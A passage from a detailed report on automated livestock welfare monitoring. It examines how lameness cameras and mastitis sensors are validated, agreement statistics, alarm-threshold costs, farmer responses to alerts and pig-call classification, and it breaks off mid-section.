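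Researchers then need human scores again to test the finished system. If the vet misjudges a cow and the camera scores her correctly, the test counts the camera's score as an error. It also counts a sore foot that both miss as a success.

### The camera against the vet

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues at the University of Liverpool ran the first published test, a pilot on three farms in north-west England and north Wales between November 2020 and February 2021. One vet scored the whole milking herd about once a week without seeing the camera's scores, and CattleEye did not see the vet's. Across 6,040 pairs of scores, the camera and the vet agreed 87% of the time on whether the cow was lame. Among the 903 cows that a second vet also scored, the two vets agreed with each other on 88% and the camera agreed with each of them on 86%. CattleEye paid for the study, joined the discussions that led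 to its design and approved the manuscript, but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

The vet also attended foot trimming and recorded what was wrong with the feet of 84 cows. The reported percentages imply that only 21 of them had potentially painful lesions (areas of damage). The camera had flagged 11 of these cows (52%), and the vet's own mobility scores had flagged 6 (29%). The vet also raised fewer false alarms, so the two were equally accurate overall, at 74%. Farmers Weekly reported that further analysis of the technology had found it "more accurate" than the human scorers.

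*Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system* (Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger study also from Liverpool, compared CattleEye with four trained vets on 11 British farms. The vets' 42 scoring sessions gave 40,116 pairs, each matching a vet's score with the camera's average for the week. More than 80% of the time, the camera and the vets agreed on whether a cow was lame.

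A vet then recorded foot lesions in 2,515 cows at trimming, and 758 of them also had a vet's mobility score from one to three days earlier. For severe lesions, the camera had a sensitivity of 0.53 and a specificity of 0.74. The vets' mobility scores did slightly better, at 0.60 and 0.78, whereas the camera had appeared to do better in the pilot.

At these rates, if 1,000 cows came up for trimming and 100 had a severe lesion, the camera would have flagged 53 of those 100 and 234 of the other 900. The vet would have flagged 60 and 198. So fewer than one in five of the cows the camera flagged, and fewer than one in four of those the vet flagged, would have a severe lesion, though some of the others would have milder ones. The camera would have missed 47 cows with severe lesions, and the vet 40.

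Siachos and colleagues conclude that the system performs about as well as experienced human assessors. That is a fair reading of their figures, but matching human assessors is a modest standard.

### Two statistics that disagree

Two scorers who each call most cows sound will agree on most cows even if they know nothing about lameness. Statisticians therefore use measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. Siachos and colleagues used two of these measures. For the four-grade scale, weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.24 to 0.34, customarily labelled "fair", while Gwet's agreement coefficient was 0.81 to 0.93, customarily labelled "almost perfect".

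Both measures have the same form, where P is the share of cows on which the scorers agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance:

agreement beyond chance = (P − C) ÷ (1 − C)

They differ in how they estimate C. Suppose Ann and Ben each grade the same 200 cows as lame or sound. Each calls 10% of the cows lame, and they agree on 85%.

| | Ben: lame | Ben: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
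| Ann: lame | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Ann: sound | 15 | 165 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

In the kappa formula, chance agreement (C) is the share of cows Ann and Ben would agree on if each graded a random 10% "lame". Both would say "lame" for 1% of cows (0.1 × 0.1) and "sound" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so C is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.17.

Gwet's coefficient assumes that scorers guess only about difficult cows, and that few cows are difficult when nearly all fall into one grade. With two grades, C, the agreement expected by chance, is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. The coefficient, called AC1 in this simple case, is (0.85 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.82. The other measure gives 0.17 for the same 200 cows.

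Anagnostopoulos and colleagues attribute the low kappas in their pilot to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low because the condition is rare, even though the scorers agree on most cases. Their explanation is reasonable, because if two scorers each called half the cows lame and still agreed on 85% of them, kappa would be 0.70.

But a high Gwet's coefficient (AC1) can be misleading too. If a broken camera scores every cow as sound in a herd where the vet calls 10% lame, the camera and the vet agree on 90% of cows. Kappa is 0, but AC1 is 0.89, which counts as almost perfect agreement by the customary labels even though the camera never finds a lame cow.

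In *Dairy cattle lameness scoring systems, measures of agreement and diagnostic test evaluation*, Poudel, Shepley and Cramer (2026) tested two commercial camera systems, A and B, against a visual scorer between April 2025 and January 2026. They report near-perfect agreement on severe lameness, with an AC1 of 0.97 for system A and 0.96 for system B. But system A flagged only 34% of the cows that the scorer had graded as severely lame, and system B only 38%. Under 3% of the cows were severely lame, so the systems could miss most of them and still agree with the scorer about nearly the whole herd.

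For the four-grade scale, the weighted versions give partial credit for near misses. Under the Liverpool pilot's weights, two scores one grade apart get eight-ninths of the credit for an exact match. This is sensible for someone who wants a general picture of the herd, but less so for a cow whose true grade is 2 and recorded grade is 1, because she is lame and has been recorded as not lame.

Unlike the two coefficients, sensitivity measures how likely someone is to notice a lame cow, which is what matters to her. In the invented example, Ben recognised 5 of the 20 cows that Ann called lame, so his sensitivity was 25%. Sensitivity is the figure to look for when a company quotes its agreement with vets.

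### What gait and lesions leave out

Tests so far have compared the cameras with either a mobility score given by a person or the state of the cow's feet at trimming. The results look similar for both standards.

| Study | Reference standard | System: sensitivity / specificity | Vet: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | First vet's mobility score | 0.51 / 0.90 | 0.51 / 0.92 (second vet) |
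| Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | Potentially painful foot lesions | 0.52 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.89 |
| Siachos and colleagues | Severe foot lesions | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Poudel and colleagues, system A | Visual score, lame | 0.47 / 0.79 | |
| Poudel and colleagues, system B | Visual score, lame | 0.51 / 0.79 | |

An older system with a 3D camera had higher sensitivity. In *Performance of human observers and an automatic … locomotion scoring method* (2018), it flagged 72% to 74% of the cows that human observers called lame, about the same share as a second observer did. But it reached that sensitivity by calling far too many cows lame. Its specificity was only 65% to 68%, against 89% for the second observer.

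A mobility score records how a cow walks, which depends on more than pain. A cow in pain may still walk normally, especially if her feet are sore on both sides and she has no good leg to favour. She may also walk badly because the floor is slippery or an old injury has left her stiff. The scorer's habits affect the score too.

Lesions are firmer evidence because a trimmer can lift the foot and see them, and they also show what needs treating. But a lesion is tissue damage, and people still have to judge how much it hurts. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues set reasonable rules for this. They counted any sole ulcer as potentially painful, for example, but counted digital dermatitis, an infection of the skin above the heel, only at its highest grade.

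The share of affected cows that a camera catches depends on which lesions count. Siachos, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues tried two definitions on the same cows in *Evaluation of a fully automated video surveillance system for cattle lameness detection*, an earlier conference abstract funded by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. When they counted only severe lesions, 9.6% of cows qualified and the camera flagged 40% of them. When they included moderate lesions, 43.6% qualified and the camera flagged 23%. The share the vet identified also fell, from 53% to 29%. If moderate lesions hurt, most of the cows in pain on those farms walked well enough to avoid being flagged.

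Foot inspection also misses lameness caused by problems elsewhere, such as in the hip or knee. *Computer Vision for Cattle Health and Welfare Monitoring* reports that 70% to 90% of lameness cases involve hoof lesions. In a study that uses lesions as the standard for lameness, a camera that correctly flags a cow with a bad hip or knee is scored as wrong.

Giving a lame cow a painkiller and watching whether she walks better would test for pain more directly, since an improvement would suggest that she had been hurting. If she walked no better, she might still be in pain, because the drug could have been the wrong one or the dose too low.

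The strongest evidence for the camera concerns change over time. In the 2025 study, cows with severe lesions had higher scores than cows with mild or moderate ones from 23 days before trimming. Siachos and colleagues also found that the camera was more sensitive than the vets when they used all the scores from the 30 days before trimming and chose the best thresholds. Thresholds that work best on one set of cows usually do somewhat worse on the next. In the earlier abstract, cows with severe lesions scored on average 9.4 points higher than unaffected cows, which is well under half the width of one grade, so many cows in the two groups must have had similar scores. Still, a camera that films every milking can record a slow change that a vet who visits once a month cannot observe.

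Researchers have also begun to use the scores to study breeding. GEA (2025) announced that the US Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding and the University of Minnesota had used CattleEye data to show that lameness is partly heritable. Breeding cows with sounder feet could spare many animals pain. But if breeders select bulls whose daughters get low scores, they will favour cows with healthy feet and also, to some extent, cows who show less pain when their feet hurt. Breeders would also need lesion records to tell the two apart.

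### Do the cows end up less lame?

Better detection helps a cow only if someone treats her and the treatment works. FarmingUK reports that in a University of Liverpool trial on one large British dairy farm, cows monitored by CattleEye had a cumulative incidence of severe lameness four times lower than the other cows, and 2.5 times fewer moderate and chronic cases. The article's opening omits "severe" and refers to up to four times fewer "incidences of lameness".

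FarmingUK doesn't name a paper or report how many cows took part, how the team divided them into groups, who paid for the trial, or who judged which cows were lame at the end. If the farm put its younger cows in the camera group, for example, they would have gone lame less often anyway. If the trimmer saw the camera group more often, the extra trimming could account for the result. The only person the article quotes by name is a business development manager at CattleEye. The reported four-fold reduction may be real, but the article doesn't give enough information to judge it, and one farm would be weak evidence for a general claim even if the trial was well run.

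*An evaluation of early intervention protocols* (Cramer, Shepley and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller trial in a herd of 2,300 cows. Each week, the researchers identified cows whose CattleEye scores had been rising for two weeks, ranked them by how steeply the scores had risen, and put every other one on the foot trimmer's list. As a result, 64 cows went to the trimmer early and 68 did not. Over the next 56 days, the untrimmed cows spent 13% of the time with a score above their previous worst, compared with 11% for the trimmed cows.

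The difference looked larger in some groups. Among cows in their first lactation, early trimming cut the share of bad days by 10.2 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a cut of 25.5 points to a rise of 5. Among cows with the lowest starting scores, the cut was 18.8 points, with an interval from a cut of 37.8 points to no change. Cramer and colleagues take this as support for early trimming in those groups, but the support is weak because splitting 132 cows into groups will often produce a promising figure in one of them. Three of the five authors worked for CattleEye, and the camera under study also measured the outcome. If trimming temporarily changes how a cow walks without relieving her pain, the camera might score her as improved.

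Farms that buy a camera often change other things at the same time. Business Wales' *Moreton Farm Project Update* (2025) describes a Welsh farm that installed CattleEye, brought in the foot trimmer every fortnight and then every week at peak times, and trained its staff to treat feet between visits. Combining these measures is good for the cows, but it makes the camera's contribution hard to measure.

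The evidence from Highfields Farm is more ambiguous. Its lameness rate fell to the low teens after the camera went in, but Farmers Weekly reports that it is too early to credit the camera, because the farm is removing cows with persistently poor scores from the herd. The rate falls whether a lame cow recovers or is removed, so a supermarket that looked only at the rate could not tell which had happened, even though the two outcomes are very different for the cow.

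Riley also told Farmers Weekly that the trimmer now sees more cows without much wrong with them, and took this as a sign that the farm was catching cases early. That may be right, but false alarms would look the same. The farm could find out by leaving some of these cows untrimmed and checking whether they went lame, as Cramer and colleagues did, though any cows who did go lame would suffer for the sake of the test.

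### Marks & Spencer's 46 farms

M&S announced the rollout in August 2026. The retailer initiated it by including real-time monitoring in an enhanced "Milk Pledge" to its dairy suppliers, part of a programme called Plan A for Farming. Even farmers who dislike the idea have more reason to accept a camera if they sell milk to M&S than if they only see it advertised. This could bring cameras to farmers who underestimate lameness and so tend not to buy them.

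According to FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026), M&S has not said whether farmers will have to pay for installation or a subscription, or how many cows the cameras will cover. The company says it has put more than £7 million into agricultural innovation over the past decade and will provide another £7 million over the next five years, but this money also covers projects on beef and parsnips.

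Sillitoe (2026), in *AI innovation*, says the scores are meant to help farmers and vets assess individual animals. Neither Sillitoe nor FarmingUK reports whether M&S's own staff will see them. This matters to the cows because the buyer's access could change the farmer's motives. A farmer who knows that M&S can see the scores may call a hoof trimmer sooner, or may send a lame cow to slaughter before she worsens the farm's scores.

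Farmers made encouraging changes during the trials. According to DairyReporter, they redesigned stalls, fitted bedding to individual cows' size and shape, and changed feeding schedules so that cows spent less time standing. Standing for long periods is hard on the feet, so less standing may prevent lameness as well as discomfort. These examples all concern comfort and behaviour, and M&S has not reported a change in lameness.

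They also come from a part of the system that the Liverpool studies did not test. Siachos and colleagues evaluated mobility scores, which CattleEye takes from cows as they walk away from milking. M&S says the technology uses cameras already in dairy parlours, but cows lie down, feed and mix with one another in the barn. A camera at the parlour exit cannot measure those behaviours, and M&S has not explained how the system does.

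M&S says that tests found the algorithm performs as well as a trained welfare assessor. The 2025 study broadly supports this for lameness, though the trained assessors missed 40% of the severe lesions. M&S has cited no published test of the "cow comfort score", which combines lying, feeding, movement and social behaviour. It is also hard to say what a correct comfort score would be. Two assessors can check a lameness score by watching the same cow walk, but to check a comfort score they would first have to agree on how many hours of lying make up for a lack of company, without being able to ask the cow.

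### What the industry's own guidance asks for

The *Position statement on the use of automated detection methods for lameness* sets out what buyers should expect. It comes from the Dairy Cattle Mobility Steering Group of the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), a British body that farmers fund through a levy. Its aim is to find "cows likely to benefit from treatment", which is a better target than a mobility grade because it concerns what somebody can do for the animal.

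The group wants independent, peer-reviewed validation against both mobility scores and foot lesions, covering at least infectious and non-infectious lesions. It prefers tests on several farms, including some whose cows were not used to train the algorithm. It also wants companies to publish the results within two years of putting a system on sale, and people to keep scoring cows and examining feet in the meantime.

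CattleEye meets a good part of this. Two peer-reviewed Liverpool papers tested its mobility scores against both reference standards, first on three farms and then on 11. That puts it ahead of most of the market on validation, judging by the low rates that Tuyttens and colleagues reported in 2022, before either paper came out.

The independence of the evidence is harder to judge because the company funded the pilot. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues also don't say whether the system had been trained on footage from their three farms, which already had it. CattleEye's evidence was late by AHDB's standard. Farms were using the system by November 2020 and the first peer-reviewed paper appeared in June 2023, although the team had presented early results at a vets' conference in October 2021.

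AHDB also asks for regular calibration, so that lameness rates from different farms are comparable. Poudel and colleagues found that two commercial systems agreed poorly when they scored cows on the same 0 to 100 scale, with scores differing by 10 points on average. A farm that switched from one brand to the other could therefore appear to gain or lose many lame cows overnight. M&S avoids this problem by using a single supplier, but a farm assurance scheme that compared herds with different cameras would face it.

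AHDB says that after a farm installs a system, people should continue to assess mobility by eye and examine feet, to make sure that the technology works on that farm. These checks are in addition to the daily inspection that the law requires. This recommendation would protect cows most directly, but it is also the most likely to lapse. M&S says that independent vets will keep making regular visits, which partly meets the recommendation. The farm will learn roughly how many lame cows it is missing if those vets also score cows the camera hasn't flagged and look at some of their feet. If the vets look only at flagged cows, nobody will find the other lame cows until their lameness is obvious.

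## Illness alarms: who pays for a missed case and who for a false one

Lameness usually worsens over weeks, so a camera that misses a lame cow on Monday may still detect the problem on Friday. But mastitis can make a cow seriously ill within hours, and an alarm helps her only if it goes off in time and someone then checks her.

If the alarm misses a sick cow, she stays in pain for longer and may die, and the farmer loses milk. If it goes off for a healthy cow, the farmer loses time and the cow may get a drug she doesn't need. A lower alarm threshold means fewer missed cases but more false alarms, so whoever sets it also decides who bears more of the harm.

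### What the sensors pick up

In an ordinary milking parlour, the milker can squirt a little milk from each teat and look at it. A milking robot works with nobody present, so its makers build in sensors to detect abnormal milk. The most common type measures how well the milk conducts electricity, which changes when inflammation makes the udder's blood vessels leaky and alters the balance of salts in the milk.

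Conductivity also varies with the milk's temperature and fat content, so the software looks for differences within one cow. The udder has four quarters, each with its own teat. Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) describe four manufacturers' rules in *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Automatic Milking Systems*. One GEA list shows cows whose quarters differ from each other by at least 30%. Lemmer-Fullwood's system looks for a quarter that differs by 35% from its own ten-day average. Lely adds milk yield, milk temperature and the somatic cell count, the number of body cells in the milk, many of them white blood cells fighting an infection.

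Collars, leg tags and stomach capsules detect changes in a cow's body and behaviour. A sick cow tends to eat and move less, and she may have a fever. These signs fit many illnesses, and some changes in the readings have harmless causes. For example, a long drink of cold water can lower a stomach capsule's temperature reading for at least three hours.

### What counts as mastitis

Vets call mastitis clinical when they can see it, for example as flakes, clots or watery milk, with or without a swollen udder. Subclinical mastitis has no visible signs, but it raises the milk's cell count. If a sensor flags a cow whose milk looks normal but has far too many cells, the alarm is false when judged by visible signs and correct when judged by cell count.

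Bausewein and colleagues found that cows with high cell counts in two successive monthly tests were more likely than others to set off an alarm without having clinical mastitis. *Field validation of protocols developed to evaluate in-line mastitis detection systems* addresses this by separately testing how well a system finds clinical cases soon enough to treat them and how well it finds cows whose high cell counts lower the quality of the milk in the farm's tank.

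Bacterial cultures don't reliably show whether an udder quarter has clinical mastitis. For *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (2026), Pries, Nankemann and colleagues cultured milk from 400 quarters. Microbes grew in 49% of the samples from quarters without clinical mastitis, and nothing grew in 7 of the 45 samples from quarters that had it. In the California Mastitis Test, a farmer mixes milk with a reagent and estimates the cell count by eye within minutes, but Vet Times (2025) notes that the result depends on the operator's skill and is slightly subjective.

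Researchers also have to decide how soon after an alarm a cow must fall ill for the alarm to count as correct. Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues (2010), in *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis*, reviewed 16 studies and found time windows ranging from none to 17 days. Sensors scored better with longer windows. A long window suits a seller, but a farmer who checks a flagged cow and finds normal milk will probably dismiss the alarm, even if the cow falls ill three days later.

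None of these standards measures how much the udder hurts. Clinical mastitis is painful, and a cow with a high cell count may feel some discomfort too.

### The ISO target

Writers on mastitis sensors often judge them against ISO 20966, the international standard for milking robots. ISO published the current edition, *Automatic milking installations*, in 2007 and confirmed it in 2023. Sources disagree on the accuracy it recommends. Hogeveen and colleagues give a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity above 99%, while Bausewein and colleagues give the same specificity but a sensitivity of 70%. Hogeveen and colleagues were citing the final draft, and said its recommendations were still under discussion, so the published edition may have lowered the sensitivity figure.

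Manufacturers don't have to meet either figure. Both come from Annex C, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as "informative", meaning it offers guidance, in its published table of contents. The annex gives examples of how to evaluate systems for detecting milk that contains blood or has changed in consistency. The examples therefore concern keeping bad milk out of the tank, which overlaps with finding sick cows but isn't the same task. ISO is now drafting a new standard that covers milking machines and robots together.

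### Recent results on farms

Bausewein and colleagues visited 114 Bavarian farms with milking robots and had technicians examine the udder of every milking cow, whether or not the robot had flagged her. Checking the unflagged cows is the only way to count missed cases directly. Of about 7,100 cows in the analysis, 239 had clinical mastitis. Only three of those had signs of illness beyond the udder, such as fever.

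| Robot maker | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 61% | 89% |
| GEA | 76% | 79% |
| Lely | 78% | 86% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood | 68% | 92% |

By these figures, the robots flagged about 170 of the 239 cows with clinical mastitis and roughly 900 cows without it, so about 16% of the alarms were correct.

Bausewein and colleagues are too generous in calling the detection of clinical mastitis sufficient for animal welfare. They count three of the four robot makers as reaching 80% sensitivity because the confidence intervals include 80%, although all four estimates are below it. A smaller study would have wider intervals, making this standard easier to meet. The robots also missed about 70 cows with mastitis, though most probably had mild cases.

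In 2025, Pries and colleagues followed up 102 mastitis alerts from smaXtec stomach capsules on nine German farms. On the day that staff took milk samples, 21 of the cows had clinical mastitis, and another 19 developed it within four days. The positive predictive value was therefore 21%, or 39% with the later cases included. The researchers had assumed 80% when they planned the study.

The share of correct alerts also varied widely between farms, from all nine on one to only one of 17 on another. Farm staff made the diagnoses knowing that the system had flagged the cow, and smaXtec had supplied the contacts for eight of the nine farms. Either fact could have biased the results in the system's favour. However, the system flagged five of the eight severe cases before the farmer could diagnose them, and early warning helps a cow most in severe cases.

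### Two sick cows in two hundred

Most alarms for rare illnesses are false, even when the system is fairly accurate. If two cows in a herd of 200 are ill on a given day, a system with a sensitivity of 0.80 will flag 1.6 of them on average.

If the system's specificity is 0.95, it flags 5% of the 198 healthy cows, or 9.9, along with 1.6 sick ones, so about 14% of its 11.5 alarms are correct. If the specificity is 0.99, it flags only 1.98 healthy cows, and about 45% of its 3.58 alarms are correct. The system finds no more sick cows than before, but the farmer now finds one behind nearly every second alarm instead of every seventh.

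Mastitis may be rarer than this. Hogeveen and colleagues put clinical cases at about four in every 10,000 milkings. At that rate, a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would be right in about 3% of its alarms. The Bavarian technicians found clinical mastitis in 3.4% of cows, a rate 85 times as high. Part of the gap comes from whether a case is counted once or for as long as the cow is ill, and part from how thoroughly people check.

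### Where to set the alarm

A positive predictive value of 14% sounds terrible, but whether it is acceptable depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a particular cow is ill. If the system alerts the farmer, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, it risks a missed case, with an expected cost of p × C_missed. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

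p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

Suppose a false alarm costs the farmer 5, for the time spent finding and examining the cow, and a missed case costs 45 in lost milk and later treatment. The farmer is then better off being alerted to any cow whose chance of being ill is above 5 ÷ (5 + 45), or one in ten, even though most alarms near that threshold will be false.

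The calculation so far leaves out the cow's suffering. If that counts for a further 50 in a missed case, the total loss from the missed case is 95 and the threshold falls to 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05.

The weight of 50 is a moral choice. A vet can say that mastitis hurts and roughly how long it lasts, but no test converts the pain into the same units as the farmer's lost milk. Somebody who gives the pain no weight keeps the threshold at 0.10, while a weight of 500 lowers it to 0.009, below the 1% of cows that are ill in this herd. With that weight, the farmer should examine every cow every day unless the sensors show that she is unusually likely to be well.

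Counting the cow's interests doesn't always justify more alarms, because false alarms harm her too. Someone may separate her from the herd, restrain her and handle her udder. If that harm counts as 5, the total for a false alarm is 10 and the threshold is 10 ÷ 105, or 0.095, which is almost back to its original value.

A cow may also get drugs after a false alarm. Of the 62 cows in the smaXtec study that did not develop clinical mastitis, 39 received medication: 32 got only an anti-inflammatory painkiller and seven got antibiotics. Some of these treatments may have prevented mastitis or eased a fever with another cause. But Pries and colleagues point out that German guidelines allow antibiotics for cows without visible mastitis only in special cases, after a laboratory test. Needless antibiotics also harm people and other animals by encouraging resistant bacteria, and the formula above leaves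 out that harm too.

The weight given to the cow's suffering can decide whether a system is worth having. The next table uses the same herd and a sensitivity of 0.80, and assumes that without the system nobody would notice the two sick cows, which is harsh on the farmer. The last column adds 50 for each missed cow's suffering.

| Specificity | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right | Daily cost to the farmer | Daily cost including the cow's suffering |
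|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | | 90 | 190 |
| 0.86 | 27.7 | 5% | 157 | 177 |
| 0.95 | 9.9 | 14% | 68 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 45% | 28 | 48 |

At a specificity of 0.86, about what Lely's robots achieved in Bavaria, the system would leave the farmer worse off but help the sick cows. The costs in this example are invented, but the conflict is real, because a farmer who spends labour on every false alarm and bears only part of the loss from a missed case has a reason to prefer a higher alarm threshold than is best for the cow.

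Manufacturers usually choose the initial setting. DeLaval advises farmers to check a cow when its mastitis index reaches 1.4, and treats 2.0 as an acute warning. Earlier researchers had suggested using 2.0 or more to detect abnormal milk and keep the tank's cell count low. Bausewein and colleagues found that raising the threshold made false alarms much rarer but cut sensitivity drastically. Farmers with Lely or Lemmer-Fullwood robots can adjust the limits. But the warning lists don't give the probability that a cow has clinical mastitis, so a farmer applying the formula would have to guess p.

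### What farmers do with the alarms

The formula also assumes that somebody responds to the alarm. Tuyttens and colleagues report that only 21% of disease alerts led dairy farmers to look at the cow, and they credit the figure to a 2013 paper by Hogeveen, Buma and Jorritsma. But the details they give match a different study, Eckelkamp and Bewley's *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020), which followed 1,171 cows on four commercial farms in Kentucky from October 2015 to October 2016.

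Each cow wore a leg tag that recorded her steps and lying time, and a collar that recorded her eating time. An alert went onto a daily list whenever any of these measures fell at least 30% below her average for the previous ten days. The farmers sorted the alerts by whether they believed them and whether they had gone to look at the cow. Over the year there were 24,012 alerts, or about 16 per farm per day.

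The farmers believed 55% of the alerts, doubted 8%, and apparently did not judge the other 37%. They looked at the cow in 21% of cases, ranging from 2% on one farm to 45% on another, so they often believed an alert without checking the cow. Nobody independently examined the cows, so the 55% reflects the farmers' confidence, not the system's accuracy.

Farmers were more likely to believe an alert and check the cow when the list had 20 alerts or fewer. They also responded more during the working week and to cows that had recently calved, which are at high risk of illness. They took alerts about eating, activity or several behaviours more seriously than alerts about lying time alone, although lying time set off the most alerts. Over the year, they became more likely to ignore alerts completely.

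Some of this is sensible, because a day with forty alerts may be a day when the feed changed or the weather turned hot, and then most of the cows are probably fine. The difference between weekdays and weekends is harder to defend from the cow's point of view, since an infection that starts on Saturday is no milder than one that starts on a weekday. The farmers were presumably short of time or staff.

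The 2013 paper, on mastitis alerts from robots, had a worse result. On seven Dutch farms over three weeks, farmers checked about 3% of the alerts. Two-thirds of the cows they checked had clinical mastitis, so they chose well, but they missed 74% of the clinical cases among the alerts. Farmers' own accounts of their habits are more reassuring. In *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices for and satisfaction with the detection of clinical mastitis* (2023), 68% of 47 Bavarian robot users said they checked the warning lists twice a day. They spent a median of five minutes a day on the lists, which is enough to read them but hardly enough to find and examine several cows.

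Lowering the alert threshold can mean that fewer sick cows get attention, because farmers have limited time to check alerts. Suppose a system sends ten alerts a day, which include 1.2 sick cows on average. If the farmer checks five at random, 0.6 sick cows get attention on average. At a lower threshold, the system sends thirty alerts that include 1.6 sick cows. Even if the farmer finds time to check six, only 0.32 sick cows get attention. Ranking the alerts by probability of illness would avoid most of this loss, because the farmer could check the most likely cases first.

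Farmers can also trust alarms too much, though Tuyttens and colleagues found little evidence of this. Their one example, a report that 15% of dairy farmers relied only on heat sensors to decide when to inseminate, isn't about illness. They worry that a farmer who trusts a system blindly will treat healthy cows it flags and stop watching for sick ones it misses.

Seven of the nine German capsule farms used the alerts as their main way of detecting mastitis, though all nine said they confirmed the alerts by some other method. Even so, most of the cows that never developed clinical mastitis got drugs. How much a farmer should trust the alerts depends on how often they have been right on that farm. A farmer whose nine alerts were all correct should respond to the tenth at once, while the one with a single correct alert out of 17 has good reason to look for other signs before treating. To know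 how often the alerts are right, farmers need to record what each check found.

### The sick cows that nobody flagged

Even a careful record of alerts leaves out the missed cases. Pries and colleagues could not calculate the sensitivity of the capsules because nobody examined the unflagged cows daily. If a farm examines only the cows the system flags, the system will appear to catch every case of mastitis, a sensitivity of 100%. An unflagged cow enters the record only if she becomes ill enough for somebody to notice. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to favour high alert thresholds, because customers complain about false alarms but rarely find out about missed cases.

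People who watch the whole herd can find sick animals that an alert system misses. *Using precision tools to manage and evaluate the effects of mineral and protein/energy supplements* describes 60 young beef cattle wearing CowManager sensors. The system sent 146 health alerts about 34 of them, and three of those 34 needed treatment, all for foot rot, a painful foot infection. Staff found nine more animals with foot rot that the system had never flagged, so anyone who had followed up only the alerts would have found three of the twelve cases.

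The sickest cows may be the hardest for a robot to detect. Bausewein and colleagues warn that a cow with severe mastitis may be too ill to walk to the robot, in which case the robot's milk sensors have nothing to measure. Their analysis also left out 37 cows that had gone more than 24 hours without milking. Some of these may have been well, but if others were ill, the robots' true sensitivity was lower than the published figures.

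A farm could estimate how many cases it misses by examining a few randomly chosen unflagged cows each day. If two cows in the herd of 200 are ill each day, there would be 730 cases a year, counting each day a cow is ill as one case. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the system would flag 584 of them and miss 146. Five random checks a day would cover about 2.7% of the unflagged cows and find about four missed cases. Dividing four by 2.7% gives an estimate of roughly 150 missed cases, and 584 ÷ (584 + 150) gives a sensitivity of about 80%, which matches the true value.

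Four cases are too few for one farm to rely on. If the farm happened to find two, it would estimate a sensitivity of 89%, and if it found seven, 69%. But a hundred farms using the same system could pool their checks and get a fairly precise figure within a year. The checks would also be fairer if the person doing them had a mixed list of cows and didn't know which ones the system had flagged, since someone who expects to find mastitis looks harder for it.

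Each mastitis check could be as simple as looking at the first squirts of milk from each teat and running a California Mastitis Test. The handling is mild for a healthy cow, but the checks take the farmer's time every day and usually find nothing. The information is worth more to the manufacturer and the system's other users than to the farm that collects it, so it would be reasonable for the manufacturer to pay for the checks.

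## Reading calls and faces, and asking animals through their choices

Researchers have trained software to estimate from calls and faces whether an animal feels good or bad, and a British egg company has begun a trial in its hen houses. If this works, it would fill a large gap in farm monitoring, because a pig in a bare pen can have a healthy weight and clear lungs and still be miserable. A farmer who doubts a mastitis alarm can squirt some milk from the teat and look at it, but there is no similar way to check whether a pig is afraid.

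### How software learns that a grunt is positive

Researchers usually describe emotions by their valence, which is whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and their arousal, which is how strongly the feeling activates the body. A pig rushing to a full trough and a pig running from a person may be equally aroused. Welfare depends mainly on valence, which is harder to detect. Friel, Kunc and colleagues (2019), in *Positive and negative contexts predict duration of pig vocalisations*, observed that there are good signs of arousal but few clear signs of valence, especially positive valence.

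Training software to recognise valence usually goes like this:

1. Researchers record animals in known situations, such as suckling, being left alone or being castrated.
2. They cut the recordings into single calls and label each call "positive" or "negative" according to its situation.
3. Software turns each call into a spectrogram, a picture with time along the bottom, frequency up the side and loudness shown as brightness.
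4. A neural network of the kind used in lameness cameras processes the pictures and gives each one a probability of being positive. Training compares these outputs with the labels and adjusts the network to reduce the errors.
5. The researchers run the network on calls that they kept out of training and count how often its output matches the label.

The network receives only pictures and labels, so it can use anything in a recording that helps predict the label, including the echo of the room.

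Some calls are easy to sort. *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* (Dawkins, 2021) describes how young chicks give loud, high-pitched distress calls when they are cold, hungry or alone, and soft twitters when they are warm and with other chicks. The grunts that pigs make in good and bad situations overlap much more.

### The pig-call study

*Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter* (Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to sort pig calls. Five research groups supplied more than 38,000 recorded calls, and the team analysed 7,414 of the clearest, from 411 pigs in 19 kinds of situation. The team classed nursing, huddling and reunion with other pigs as positive, and isolation, fights, restraint, castration and the slaughterhouse as negative.

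The team first tried a traditional statistical method with four measurements of each call: its length, how fast its loudness fluctuated, where its energy lay between low and high frequencies, and how noisy it was. On calls not used to fit the method, it got the valence right 61.7% of the time, against 50.5% by chance. The neural network, which used the whole spectrogram, got 91.5% right. It also identified which of 19 situations a call came from 81.5% of the time.

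About 69% of the calls came from negative situations, so a program that labelled every call negative would have scored 69%. The network did far better than that, but the test was biased in its favour in two ways. The team split the calls at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so calls from the same pig could appear in both sets. They also kept the version of the network that did best on the test calls and reported that version's accuracy.

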